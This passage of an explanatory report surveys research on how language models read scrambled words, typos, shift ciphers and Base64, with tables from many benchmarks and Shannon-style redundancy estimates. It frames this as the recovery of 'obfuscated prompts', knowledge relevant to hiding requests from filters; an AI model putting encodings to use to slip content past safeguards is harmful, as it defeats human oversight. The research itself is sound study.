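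Keeping the first and last letters in place helps more than it seems to. It would distinguish the four anagrams in the example, "garden", "danger", "gander" and "ranged", no two of which share both letters. Context matters when several words still fit, as with "barley", "barely" and "bleary". In "The farmer harvested the baelry", only the rest of the sentence shows which word the writer meant. Wei and colleagues used only words of at least ten letters, which excludes such cases, so their results don't show that context matters little for short words.

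This doesn't explain everything. A perfect reader could identify a fully scrambled "relationship" from its letters, but the Llama models evidently could not, or their scores would have been higher. By the noisy-channel rule, a reader who is unsure about the letters should rely more on the rest of the sentence, but the scores don't show that the models did this.

One reason may be that the researchers took the score at the end of the scrambled word, so it misses whatever later words contribute. A model might also use the sentence to work out its answer without changing the hidden state at the damaged word. The Llama models may also have been worse than reasoning models at using context to make up for poor spelling. Lupyan and Yang found that only reasoning models could use Jabberwockified context well, and the Llama models were not reasoning models.

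The studies also measured recovery at different points. Wei and colleagues examined a word while the model was reading it, whereas Lupyan and Yang examined a written translation of the whole passage. Context may contribute little when the model first reads the word but a great deal by the time it writes the translation. An experiment could test this directly by scrambling short words with several possible solutions, placing each in helpful and unhelpful sentences, and checking both the hidden states and the final answer.

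The findings suggest that when an ordinary obfuscated prompt is lightly damaged, the model can identify the words mostly from their letters. Context helps more when the letters fit several words or none. A short prompt gives the model much less text than a Jabberwockified passage, but it often has several intact content words. The improvement from restoring "Netherlands" shows how much one intact content word can help.

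### Pattern matching or understanding?

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of recovery is evidence that models understand language. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) sets out the sceptical argument that models have no access to meaning, because their training data contains only text, and text by itself shows only how words are distributed, which is not the same as what they mean. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made an influential version of this argument in 2020, concluding that training on form alone could not, even in principle, teach a model meaning. One possible reply is that the hidden regularities a model infers to predict text may themselves be properties of meaning.

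Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas argue that the models' ability is not trivial, even though it is pattern matching. A search engine can't look up "He dwushed a ghanc zawk", and a system that only repeated its training text could not translate it. They think people also rely on patterns, for example when reading a blurred word that makes sense only in its sentence. Lupyan and Yang mention an earlier experiment in which adults read a Jabberwockified children's story of about 600 words. Of those who read it, 38 per cent correctly chose "an insect" as the meaning of "stronk", which had replaced "cricket". Nobody who hadn't read the story did so. This supports the idea that people can do something similar, although the models can handle much harder texts and may use a different process.

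According to a summary in Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026), the media artist Eryk Salvaggio argues that language models transform text that people supply, and that whether the models think is not what makes them important.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tests the narrower claim that superficial patterns, such as which symbols tend to occur together, can explain everything a model does. The paper defines this as a strong version of the view that models are "stochastic parrots", a popular term for systems that string words together by probability without regard to meaning. The researchers described the rules of fictional languages in plain English, without examples, and chose rules whose correct results would look very unlike ordinary text. GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and a Qwen model (with its reasoning mode on and off) each attempted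 every task 50 times.

In one task, the prompts included a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. If the models were only repeating symbols from the prompt, changing the instructions for using the list should make little difference. The rare pairs made up about 0.2 per cent of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical reply when the instructions were to write an ordinary story, and about 57 per cent when they were to write a story in a language built from those pairs. Llama, the only base model, showed no reliable difference between these two conditions.

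In another task, the models had to add an irrelevant verb to each main verb. When the instructions also said that the two verbs should be unrelated in meaning, every model produced less similar pairs. These results are good evidence against the strong version of the parrot view for most of the models tested. They are weaker evidence about understanding in general, and the researchers claim only to have shown some abstraction based on meaning. They also accept that almost any behaviour can be called pattern matching if the patterns are abstract enough, so some of the dispute is about definitions.

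The hardest task was a translation whose correct answer was mainly numbers and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt. Qwen in reasoning mode sometimes got it exactly right, and its typical answer scored 0.65 for similarity to the correct one (1 is a perfect match). GPT-4o scored only 0.06, though it had done well on a translation task that used letters, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. Following a rule was evidently much harder for these models when the answer required symbols in unfamiliar roles.

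## How much damage can a text take before a model loses its meaning?

A model can work out what a damaged word was meant to say only if the word's letters and the surrounding text still rule out the alternatives. In "Water the roses every 12 days", swapping two letters turns "roses" into "rsoes", which is not a word and has one obvious correction. Swapping the two digits turns 12 into 21, which is also a plausible number, and nothing in the sentence shows that it is wrong. Both typos swap two neighbouring characters, but only the second hides the intended meaning, so the number of changed characters is a poor measure of how much meaning a text has lost.

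### How much of English is redundant

English text can stay readable after a lot of damage because it is redundant, meaning that a reader can predict much of it from the rest. In 1951, the mathematician Claude Shannon measured this redundancy by having people guess passages one character at a time. He expressed the result in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

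If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each character would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. Shannon estimated that a reader who knows the preceding 100 characters gains only about one bit from the next. Redundancy is the share of the maximum that goes unused:

redundancy = 1 − (actual bits per character / maximum bits per character)

Shannon put it at roughly 75 per cent for ordinary literary English.

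Shannon's rate allows a rough estimate of how much information scrambling destroys. Six letters could carry up to 28 bits, but at that rate six letters of running English carry only about 6. The six letters of "garden" have 720 possible orders, so losing their order destroys log₂ 720, or about 9.5 bits. That leaves room for about 19 bits, roughly three times the 6 bits required. If the first and last letters stay in place, only 24 orders are possible and the loss is 4.6 bits.

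These are averages, so they don't guarantee that any particular word is recoverable. They also don't mean that a reader could restore a text with three-quarters of its letters deleted at random. Digits have much less redundancy than letters, because almost any sequence of digits is a valid number.

### Words that scrambling makes identical

*Typoglycemia under the Hood* counts how many English words become indistinguishable, or "collapse", when their letters are sorted alphabetically. The researchers used the 1,094,782 different words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of written and spoken British English. In the mild version, they kept the first and last letters in place and sorted only the letters between them, so "form" and "from" collapse, as do "could" and "cloud". In the extreme version, they sorted all the letters, so "silent" and "listen" also collapse.

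In the mild version, 1,372 words collapsed, about 0.12 per cent of the vocabulary. In the extreme version, 13,904 did, or 1.27 per cent. These percentages count every word equally, whether it occurs once or as often as "from". Multiplying the number of collapsing words by their average frequency gives about 2.5 million occurrences in the mild version and 36 million in the extreme one. The corpus contains about 100 million words, so extreme scrambling makes more than one word in three ambiguous, including very common ones such as "who" and "how".

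The researchers then tested whether context could identify the correct candidate. They blanked out each collapsing word and checked which candidate was most probable according to BERT, a 2018 Google model trained to fill in missing words. The most probable candidate was correct 96.58 per cent of the time in the mild version and 97.01 per cent in the extreme one. Most words that collapse together evidently occur in quite different sentences.

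BERT did much worse on some words than others. It identified "cloud" 99.9 per cent of the time but "spectre" only 39.1 per cent, because it often chose "sceptre" instead. It identified "enquire" 47.5 per cent of the time, where the alternative was the name "Enrique". Word frequency had almost no correlation with accuracy, so rarity alone doesn't explain these failures. The test was easier than reading a scrambled text, because the rest of each sentence was intact.

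The researchers also trained three small versions of BERT from scratch on Wikipedia. One learned from normal text, one from mildly sorted text and one from fully sorted text. The table shows their average scores (out of 1) on GLUE, a set of English comprehension tests.

| Training text | After 500,000 steps | After 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.712 | not trained further |
| First and last letters kept | 0.675 | 0.709 |
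| All letters sorted | 0.694 | 0.694 |

Longer training helped the model trained on mildly sorted text but not the one trained on fully sorted text. The researchers conclude that mild scrambling preserves most of the information, while extreme scrambling destroys some of it. That is plausible, but the model trained on normal text might also have improved with more training, so the mildly sorted one may not have caught up with it. Sorting also gives a word the same new spelling every time, which a model can learn like a foreign word. Random scrambling is harder to learn because it spells the same word in different ways.

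### GPT-4 and fully scrambled sentences

Tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 came close to showing how much of a randomly scrambled text a model could recover. *Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of tests called Scrambled Bench. Its main part used recent news, which the models were unlikely to have memorised.

One task was to restore a scrambled sentence. The researchers scored the result by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. The recovery rate is the share of this distance that the model removes:

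recovery rate = 1 − (distance from original to model's version / distance from original to scrambled version)

The other task was to answer a multiple-choice question from scrambled evidence. Some questions are answerable without the evidence, so the researchers also tested each model with random letters in place of the evidence. They then calculated how much of the benefit of readable evidence remained:

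benefit kept = (scrambled accuracy − random-letter accuracy) / (original accuracy − random-letter accuracy)

GPT-4 answered 97.69 per cent of questions correctly with the original evidence, 93.35 per cent when every word in it was fully scrambled, and 62.14 per cent when its letters were replaced with random ones. In the last case, the model could still use the intact question, answer choices and digits. With scrambled evidence, GPT-4 kept 87.8 per cent of the accuracy it gained from having the original evidence instead of random letters.

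| Model | Recovery rate, first and last letters kept | Recovery rate, fully scrambled | Benefit kept, fully scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7% | 95.9% | 87.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 90.8% | 77.9% | 65.6% |
| text-davinci-003 | 82.4% | 18.6% | 57.8% |
| Falcon-180B | 82.7% | below 0 | 28.4% |
| Llama-2-70B | 71.3% | below 0 | 34.3% |

A recovery rate below zero means the model's version was further from the original than the scrambled text was. The models' recovery rates were fairly similar when the first and last letters stayed in place, but differed widely when they didn't. In a separate comparison, keeping the first letter generally helped more than keeping the last.

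In a test based on scrambled dialogues, scrambling reduced accuracy more on arithmetic questions than on other kinds, even for GPT-4. An arithmetic question may depend on every quantity in the text, so misreading a single word can make the answer wrong. But on written mathematics problems with every word scrambled and the digits intact, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 66.9 to 64.2 per cent, while GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 52.8 to 29.9 per cent.

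### Ordinary typos in newer models

More recent studies mostly use realistic typos, and leading models still lose accuracy. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that typos alone lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by about 2 per cent on MMLU, a test of school and university knowledge. The researchers also tried other changes to words, such as splitting them or adding spaces. With the most harmful change on each of six tests, Claude lost an average of 6.5 points, GPT-5 with very little reasoning lost 9.3, and open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters lost between 7.1 and 9.4.

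Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured larger losses in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*. In 10 per cent of the words, they either replaced one letter with one from a neighbouring key or swapped two adjacent letters. The table shows average accuracy on four tests covering reading, everyday physical reasoning, choosing how a passage continues, and school mathematics.

| Model | Intact text | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
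|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

Surprisingly, GPT-5.4 lost more with reasoning switched on. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps. But they gave the OpenAI models only 100 questions per test, so part of the difference could be due to chance. Romanou and colleagues found a small effect in the opposite direction. When Claude wrote out its reasoning, its average loss from three kinds of damage fell from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Reasoning doesn't make a model immune to typos, but the evidence that it increases the harm they do is weak. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

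A model's accuracy on clean text is a poor guide to how well it handles typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on identifying what a user wants from a digital assistant. Among the 28 reasonably accurate models, typos lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 26 points. The model that scored highest on clean text lost nearly nine times as many points as the most robust one. Removing capitals had no measurable effect, and removing punctuation had almost none. The test used only one set of random typos, so another set might change the models' exact ranking.

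There is less evidence about missing letters and look-alike characters. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a test that deletes the final consonant of Korean syllables. Letter errors, including these deletions, consistently did more harm than missing spaces, even in two large models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B. The closest evidence on look-alikes comes from Zhu and colleagues, who imitated the character confusions of scanning software. Llama-3.3-70B's score on mathematics fell only from 95 to 93 per cent when 20 per cent of words contained such errors, but it fell to 79 per cent when 10 per cent of words had swapped letters.

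The model coped with the scanning errors even though they broke up the normal tokens more than swaps affecting the same share of words did. Zhu and colleagues think this is because the scanning errors produced pieces that followed familiar patterns, presumably from scanned documents in the training data, while the swaps produced unfamiliar pieces. The result does not show that a model would cope equally well with Cyrillic letters in an English word, which are much less common in ordinary text.

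### Why a wrong digit does more harm than a wrong letter

Zhu and colleagues also examined which typos made models fail, using mathematics problems that four open models had solved in their original form. They swapped characters in some of the words and numbers. The models answered wrongly 77 per cent of the time when a swap affected a number, and 33 per cent of the time when swaps affected only words. Once the researchers accounted for whether a number was affected, the share of damaged tokens did not reliably predict failure.

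Problems with a damaged number might also differ from the rest in other ways, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison. They took problems that contained an irrelevant sentence and damaged either the relevant text or an equally long part of the irrelevant sentence. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points when they damaged the relevant text and by 2.5 points when they damaged the irrelevant sentence. This is good evidence that where the damage occurs matters more than how much there is.

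It also helps explain why some tests seem more robust than others. A reading passage often gives the same clue several times, while a mathematics problem usually states each quantity once. When Zhu and colleagues put neighbouring-key errors in 30 per cent of the words, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on mathematics fell from 84.5 to 19.1 per cent. Its accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions fell less, from 87.8 to 54.9 per cent, but guessing alone would score about 50.

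### Model size, length and language

Models differ much more clearly under heavier noise than under ordinary typos. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted meaningless invisible characters after every character of a mathematics problem. This keeps all the original text in order but leaves no normal word tokens.

When one character was inserted after each original character, DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell only from 94.4 to 88.5 per cent, while Qwen3-30B's fell from 95.6 to 57.5 per cent, even with reasoning switched on. With three inserted characters, DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved 70.6 per cent of the problems, but Qwen3-30B solved only 2.2 per cent. Larger models in the same family consistently did better.

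*LANTERN*, which tested mostly small open models on milder noise, found no clear link between size and robustness. Some small models scored slightly higher on damaged questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, probably because models that often guess have little accuracy to lose. In the *Brittlebench* tests, the most harmful change to words lowered Llama 3.1's score by an average of 9.4 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter model. Size probably helps, but only slightly when the damage is light.

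Longer texts usually provide more context, but only if the model can read them. Zhuo and colleagues added background sentences that didn't help to solve the problem. With reasoning off, the longest addition lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 94.1 to 93.2 per cent when the text was intact, and from 43.4 to 5.2 per cent when the whole text had a character inserted after each original one. A short damaged prompt can therefore be easier for a model than a long one, unless the extra text is intact or useful.

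The effect of damage also depends on how a language is written. In the same study, inserted characters affected Qwen3-30B less in Chinese than in English, probably because each Chinese character carries more information. For the same reason, replacing a Chinese character can be more damaging than replacing an English letter. When Zhu and colleagues replaced characters in 10 per cent of the words of Chinese school mathematics problems, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 94 to 64 per cent. In the equivalent English test, neighbouring-key errors lowered its accuracy by at most a few points.

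Chinese and Korean are both well represented in training data, so these results don't show what happens in languages with little text online. Ghosh and Jyothi, whose tests are more relevant to those languages, found that unfamiliar token splits tended to hurt performance more in languages whose words the tokeniser already cuts into many pieces.

### Does a reversible change cost less?

If preserved information determines what a model can recover, models should learn altered English more easily when the original can be reconstructed exactly. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on English after reordering its tokens (words and word pieces) without changing their spelling. Some changes followed a fixed rule that a reader could reverse, while one shuffled each sentence at random. After a random shuffle, nobody can tell whether the original sentence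 was "the earth revolves around the sun" or "the sun revolves around the earth".

The researchers measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step. The table shows how much higher perplexity was for the altered text than for a matching text in normal order.

| Change | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
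| Last part of the sentence reversed | 9.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Even-numbered tokens first, then odd | 30.3% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58.3% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 33.6% | 39.3% |

The random shuffle was the hardest for every model, and its penalty rose slightly with model size in the Qwen family, while the penalty for the reversible changes mostly fell. This supports the idea that information matters, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. A reversible rule leaves the total information in a sentence unchanged, so a perfect predictor would score the same as on normal English. Shuffling adds randomness that even a model with a perfect understanding of the sentence could not predict. Ten different words can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, which adds almost 22 bits to the sentence.

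The fixed shuffle is the most informative case because it removes no information, yet it reduced performance by about 22 per cent in Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and by 17 per cent at 14 billion. Reversing part of a sentence reduced performance far less. Recovery therefore requires both a text that still contains the information and a rule that the model can learn, and a rule can be hard to learn even if it preserves all the information. The same should apply to ciphers, which also preserve all the information.

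### Recovering the gist and recovering the words

A model may be able to answer questions about a scrambled text without being able to restore it. In Scrambled Bench, text-davinci-003 removed less than a fifth of the edit distance from fully scrambled sentences, but it still got more than half the usual benefit from scrambled evidence when answering questions. Part of the gap arose because restoring scrambled text is an unusual task, and three worked examples raised the model's recovery rate from 18.6 to 37.4 per cent. Choosing between four answers also requires much less detail than writing out the sentence.

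A nearly perfect restoration can still contain a serious mistake. GPT-4 reduced the average edit distance between a fully scrambled sentence and the original from about 135 characters to 5.5. The remaining errors could be a few missing commas or one wrong surname.

Names, short words and technical terms are especially prone to such mistakes. GPT-4 correctly restored "oJn amRh" as Jon Rahm, but the sentence was about a famous golf tournament he had won, and a sentence about an unknown neighbour would not contain such a clue. In a short word, one wrong letter often produces another real word, as when "now" becomes "not", and the sentence may still make sense. A model may replace a technical term it has rarely seen with a more common word, even if few words resemble the term.

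Asking a model to clean up the text first can help or harm, depending on how much of the original text survives. When Zhuo and colleagues told Qwen3-30B to remove the inserted characters, its accuracy rose from 57.5 to 72.8 per cent. The correct text was still present, so the model only had to extract it. When Zhu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B correct typos in reading passages before answering questions, its accuracy fell from 73 to 13 per cent because it rewrote facts that the questions depended on.

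An automatic repair program given only the damaged text restored the original word 67 to 70 per cent of the time, but it didn't significantly improve accuracy for any of the four models tested. Its confident mistakes did more harm than the typos they replaced, because a fluent but incorrect word shows no sign of damage.

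## How do models read text in a cipher or an encoding?

Base64, a format that computers use to send data as plain text, turns "garden" into Z2FyZGVu. Moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet turns "garden" into tneqra. Both versions preserve the whole word, but neither resembles it closely enough for a model to match them, as it can with the misspelling "gadren". The model needs another way to recover the word.

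An encoding such as Base64 has no key, so anyone who recognises the format can reverse it. A cipher also uses a key, which selects one version of its rule from many. In a shift cipher, the key is the number of places each letter moves, from 1 to 25. The 13-place shift, called rot-13, works much like an encoding in online forums, where people use it to hide puzzle hints and spoilers and everyone knows the key.

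### How Base64 rewrites a word

Each letter of "garden" is stored as one byte, or eight binary digits. Base64 takes three bytes at a time and cuts their 24 digits into four groups of six. Each group is a number from 0 to 63, and a fixed table assigns each number a character.

| Step | gar | den |
|---|---|---|
| Three bytes | 01100111 01100001 01110010 | 01100100 01100101 01101110 |
| Four groups of six | 011001 110110 000101 110010 | 011001 000110 010101 101110 |
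| As numbers | 25, 54, 5, 50 | 25, 6, 21, 46 |
| As characters | Z2Fy | ZGVu |

There is no Base64 character for the letter a, because the digits of a letter usually end up in two neighbouring characters. But the same three letters always produce the same four characters if they fill a block. A word can start at only three positions within a block, so "garden" has three basic forms:

| Text | Blocks | Base64 |
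|---|---|---|
| my garden | my␣, gar, den | bXkgZ2FyZGVu |
| the garden | the, ␣ga, rde, n | dGhlIGdhcmRlbg== |
| a garden | a␣g, ard, en | YSBnYXJkZW4= |

Base64 encodes text in blocks and uses equals signs to fill an incomplete last block. Common fragments recur in the encoded text, especially at the beginning, where their position within a block is always the same. For example, every text that begins with "What is" starts with V2hhdCBpc in Base64. Common words recur even more regularly in a shift cipher such as rot-13, where "the" is always "gur".

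### Three routes to the meaning

One way for a model to read encoded text is through associations it learned in training. If "gur" often appeared where English would have "the", or next to an explanation of rot-13, the model could connect the two words without decoding letter by letter. Florian Hartmann's plausible conjecture in *LLMs Understand Base64* (2024) is that models learn Base64 because many web pages contain it and understanding it helps to predict what comes next.

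A model can also apply the cipher's rule. For "tneqra", it would move t back 13 places to g, n to a, and so on. Models often do this in writing, one letter at a time, before giving an answer.

Finally, a model can guess. If it has decoded enough of a sentence to recognise "water the roses in my", it can fill in "garden" without decoding the last word. These routes can work together, but they should leave different traces in the results:

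| Route | When accuracy should be high | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Associations | The cipher or fragment is common in training text | Mostly fail |
| Applying the rule | Each letter needs few steps | As easy as sentences |
| Guessing | The original text is predictable | Fail |

*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) presents random strings to Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models as shift-cipher text and treats the possible shifts as the candidate answers. A random string has no hidden message, so all shifts are equally plausible, and any consistent preference for certain shifts must come from the model.

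### Common shifts and probable sentences

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, found that the models of the time decoded text much better when the cipher was familiar and the answer was predictable. For each of the 25 possible alphabet shifts, they gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 encoded versions of 100 sentences from a news site. They told the models which shift they had used and showed them one example.

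GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of the sentences correctly with a shift of one, 76 per cent with a shift of three and at least half with a shift of 13. It decoded only 2 per cent with a shift of two, and less than 3 per cent with any other shift. GPT-3.5 scored 21 per cent with a shift of 13 and zero with every other shift. A person who could apply the rule for shifts of one and three would have no trouble with a shift of two.

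The three shifts that GPT-4 could read were also the most common ones in a large collection of web text. People use a shift of one as the simplest example, three because Julius Caesar used it, and 13 in forums. However, 13 was by far the most common, while GPT-4 did better with one and three. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents.

They then kept the shift at 13 and varied the sentences to be decoded. Some were ordinary, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They changed others by replacing words with unlikely ones, so this question became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For a third set, they shuffled the words of the unlikely sentences. GPT-4's accuracy was 51 per cent on the ordinary sentences and 13 per cent on the shuffled ones.

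When the shift is known, only one text fits the cipher, so the probability of that text should make no difference. McCoy and colleagues explain why it does with the same reasoning as the noisy-channel rule. If a model is unsure which text the letters stand for, it relies more on which text is likely. Lack of spelling knowledge is a poor explanation for the failures, because GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9 per cent of 1,000 single-token words.

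### What changes when a model writes out the letters

The models in those tests mostly had to answer directly, so they had little chance to apply the rule step by step. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, asked GPT-4 to decode seven-letter strings and write down each letter as it went. The strings ranged from real words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw", and each was exactly two tokens long. GPT-4 averaged 32 per cent when it wrote out the letters, compared with zero on most shifts when it answered directly.

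The results contained traces of all three routes. Accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12, then recovered towards 25. This makes sense if GPT-4 could count in either direction, since moving a letter back 25 places has the same result as moving it forward one. The smallest number of steps for a shift of n is:

steps = min(n, 26 − n)

By this measure, 13 should be the hardest shift, but accuracy jumped there, presumably because GPT-4 had memorised rot-13 in training. Accuracy also depended on how probable the answer was. With a shift of 13, it was 70 per cent for the most common words and 26 per cent for the least probable strings. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar patterns.

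With shifts from 20 to 23, GPT-4 often moved letters by the right number of places but in the wrong direction. It could do the arithmetic, since it solved an equivalent problem with numbers instead of letters almost perfectly.

Comparing GPT-4's final answers with the letters it had written gives more direct evidence of guessing and memory. The table shows the results for 100 strings in each condition.

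| Strings and shift | Letters wrong, answer right | Letters right, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Common words, 13 | 55 | 1 |
| Common words, 4 | 34 | 7 |
| Improbable strings, 13 | 19 | 9 |
| Improbable strings, 4 | 1 | 14 |

When the answer was a common word, GPT-4 often corrected its own mistakes. For example, after writing the letters S, T, A, Z, it might answer "stay". This tendency caused errors when the correct answer was nonsense. GPT-4 corrected mistakes more often with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 4, which suggests that it could also recall rot-13 text without relying on the letters it had written.

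Writing the letters down was essential. When the researchers told GPT-4 to work out each letter but write an asterisk in its place, its accuracy fell to about what it was when it answered directly. At each step, the model can use the letters it has already written, but it may not be able to use letters it was only told to think about.

Reasoning models write such intermediate steps without being asked. In a follow-up study, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On the shift cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable sentences to 92 per cent for the most probable. Its accuracy on the least probable sentences was nearly as high as GPT-4's had been on the most probable.

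The researchers also compared a shift of 13 with the much rarer shift of 12. o1 did about equally well with both on the most probable sentences, but better with 13 on less probable ones. It also used far more reasoning tokens for a shift of 12, even when its accuracy was the same. Training in reasoning evidently made o1 much better at applying the rule, but familiar ciphers and predictable answers were still easier for it.

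### How many letters make a cipher solvable?

When nobody supplies the key, a reader has to infer it from the text. Claude Shannon's work on secrecy, published in 1949, gives a way to estimate how much text this takes. The unicity distance is roughly the length at which only one key still produces sensible text:

unicity distance = key entropy / redundancy per letter

Key entropy is the amount of information needed to identify the key. If all keys are equally likely, it is the base-2 logarithm of their number. A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter with another according to a fixed but arbitrary table. There are 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 such tables, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so the key entropy is about 88.4 bits.

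A letter could carry up to 4.7 bits. If English uses about 1.5 of them, the redundancy is 3.2 bits per letter, and the unicity distance is 88.4 / 3.2, or about 28 letters. Shannon's lower estimate of one bit per character would give about 24 letters.

If "tneqra" were in a simple substitution cipher, it could stand for any word with six different letters, such as "planet". "When should I water the roses in my garden?" has 34 letters, so in the same kind of cipher it would probably have only one sensible solution. For a shift cipher, the formula for how many letters are needed to settle on one solution gives only about 1.5, but this is an average, and real messages can need more. For example, the four letters "htqi" decode to "cold" with a shift of five and to "frog" with a shift of two.

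The unicity distance measures information, not the work needed to find the key. AES, a modern encryption standard, can use a 128-bit key, for which the formula gives 40 letters. In theory, an English message longer than that has only one sensible solution, but no computer could try all 2¹²⁸ keys. A simple substitution cipher is much easier to break, because a program can score a trial key by how closely the decoded text resembles English, then improve the key step by step. A language model would have to do something similar in its written reasoning or in its layers. It would also have to keep track of the letters inside its tokens and apply the key without losing its place in the text.

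*Attention-Augmented LSTMs for Automatic Homophonic Ciphertext Decipherment* (2026) describes earlier neural networks, trained to break ciphers, that decoded shift ciphers and simple substitutions almost perfectly without the key. General language models have not learned to do this just by reading a lot of text. In tests reported in *Rashid* (2026), they could not undo an unknown simple substitution even when explicitly told to try. The original language was also unknown, which made the task harder than an English puzzle, and the researchers accept that training, more data or better prompts might help.

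### Decryption benchmarks

Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, tested nine methods on the same 501 texts. The prompt asked the models to identify the method and decode the message. The table shows the percentage of texts that each of three models decoded perfectly with no examples in the prompt.

| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
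|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of three | 98 | 66 | 41 |
| Morse code | 96 | 81 | 42 |
| Reversed alphabet (a↔z) | 92 | 12 | 18 |
| Bacon's code | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rail fence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vigenère | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three also scored zero on AES and two other keyed methods. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 3 per cent even on the shift of three.

A model needs more than a publicly known rule to read a cipher. Bacon's code has no key, but it replaces each letter with a group of five letters, each A or B, so a 100-letter text becomes a string of 500 As and Bs. The rail fence keeps every letter but writes the text in a zigzag over several lines, which scatters the letters of each word. GPT-4 could restore words whose letters had been scrambled, but those letters had stayed within their own word.

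The Vigenère results show that a solvable cipher isn't necessarily readable. This cipher shifts each letter by an amount set by a repeating keyword, which had nine letters in these tests. Even if those letters were random, the keyword would carry only about 42 bits. That gives a unicity distance of about 13 letters, which is the amount of ciphertext needed in principle to determine the keyword. Many of the texts had around 300 characters, far more than a solver would need.

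Maskey and colleagues conclude that models decode only methods that are common in their training data. In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) found exceptions to this. They encrypted 262 invented records, such as personal and financial details, with nine methods, including three they designed. Each model saw three examples of original and encrypted text, then had to decode a new encrypted text exactly. The table shows the percentage of perfect answers for seven of the methods.

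| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of 13 | 83.2 | 59.9 | 73.3 | 38.2 |
| Reversed alphabet | 75.2 | 79.0 | 58.8 | 3.1 |
| Text written backwards | 63.9 | 14.9 | 10.7 | 25.2 |
| ParityShift (new) | 58.2 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 1.1 |
| DualAvgCode (new) | 5.0 | 50.4 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| Neighbouring characters swapped | 6.9 | 32.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Vigenère | 1.9 | 7.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

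ParityShift changes each character according to whether its code is odd or even. DualAvgCode is based on a puzzle that OpenAI used to demonstrate o1. Claude scored 58.2 per cent on ParityShift and o1 scored 50.4 per cent on DualAvgCode, results that are hard to explain by familiarity alone. Some models can evidently infer a new rule from examples and apply it.

The low scores partly reflect strict marking. The texts averaged 134 characters, and a single wrong character counted as failure. A model with an independent 99 per cent chance of decoding each character correctly would get only about a quarter of such texts completely right. As expected, most models did worse on longer texts. o1 scored 47.6 per cent on texts averaging 70 characters and 34.4 per cent on those averaging 182, but Claude scored about 48 per cent on both.

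Li and colleagues also separated identifying the method from applying it. When they told the models which method was used, DeepSeek-R1 gained 31.8 points and o1-mini gained 14.5, while Claude gained 5.3. Much of the two reasoning models' difficulty had therefore been in identifying the method.

An ordinary obfuscated prompt usually comes with less help. According to *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), an earlier set of cipher puzzles gave models the encrypted text with no hint that they should decode it. The report's version tells models to decode the text, because its researchers thought the lack of context might hide what the models could do. *ACTS* (2026) instead removes clues that might give the method away, such as file names, to test whether models can identify a cipher from the encrypted text alone.

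These scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025, so they are weak evidence about current ones. The models were also tested without tools. A model that can run code can decode Base64 exactly with one line.

### Base64 and random strings

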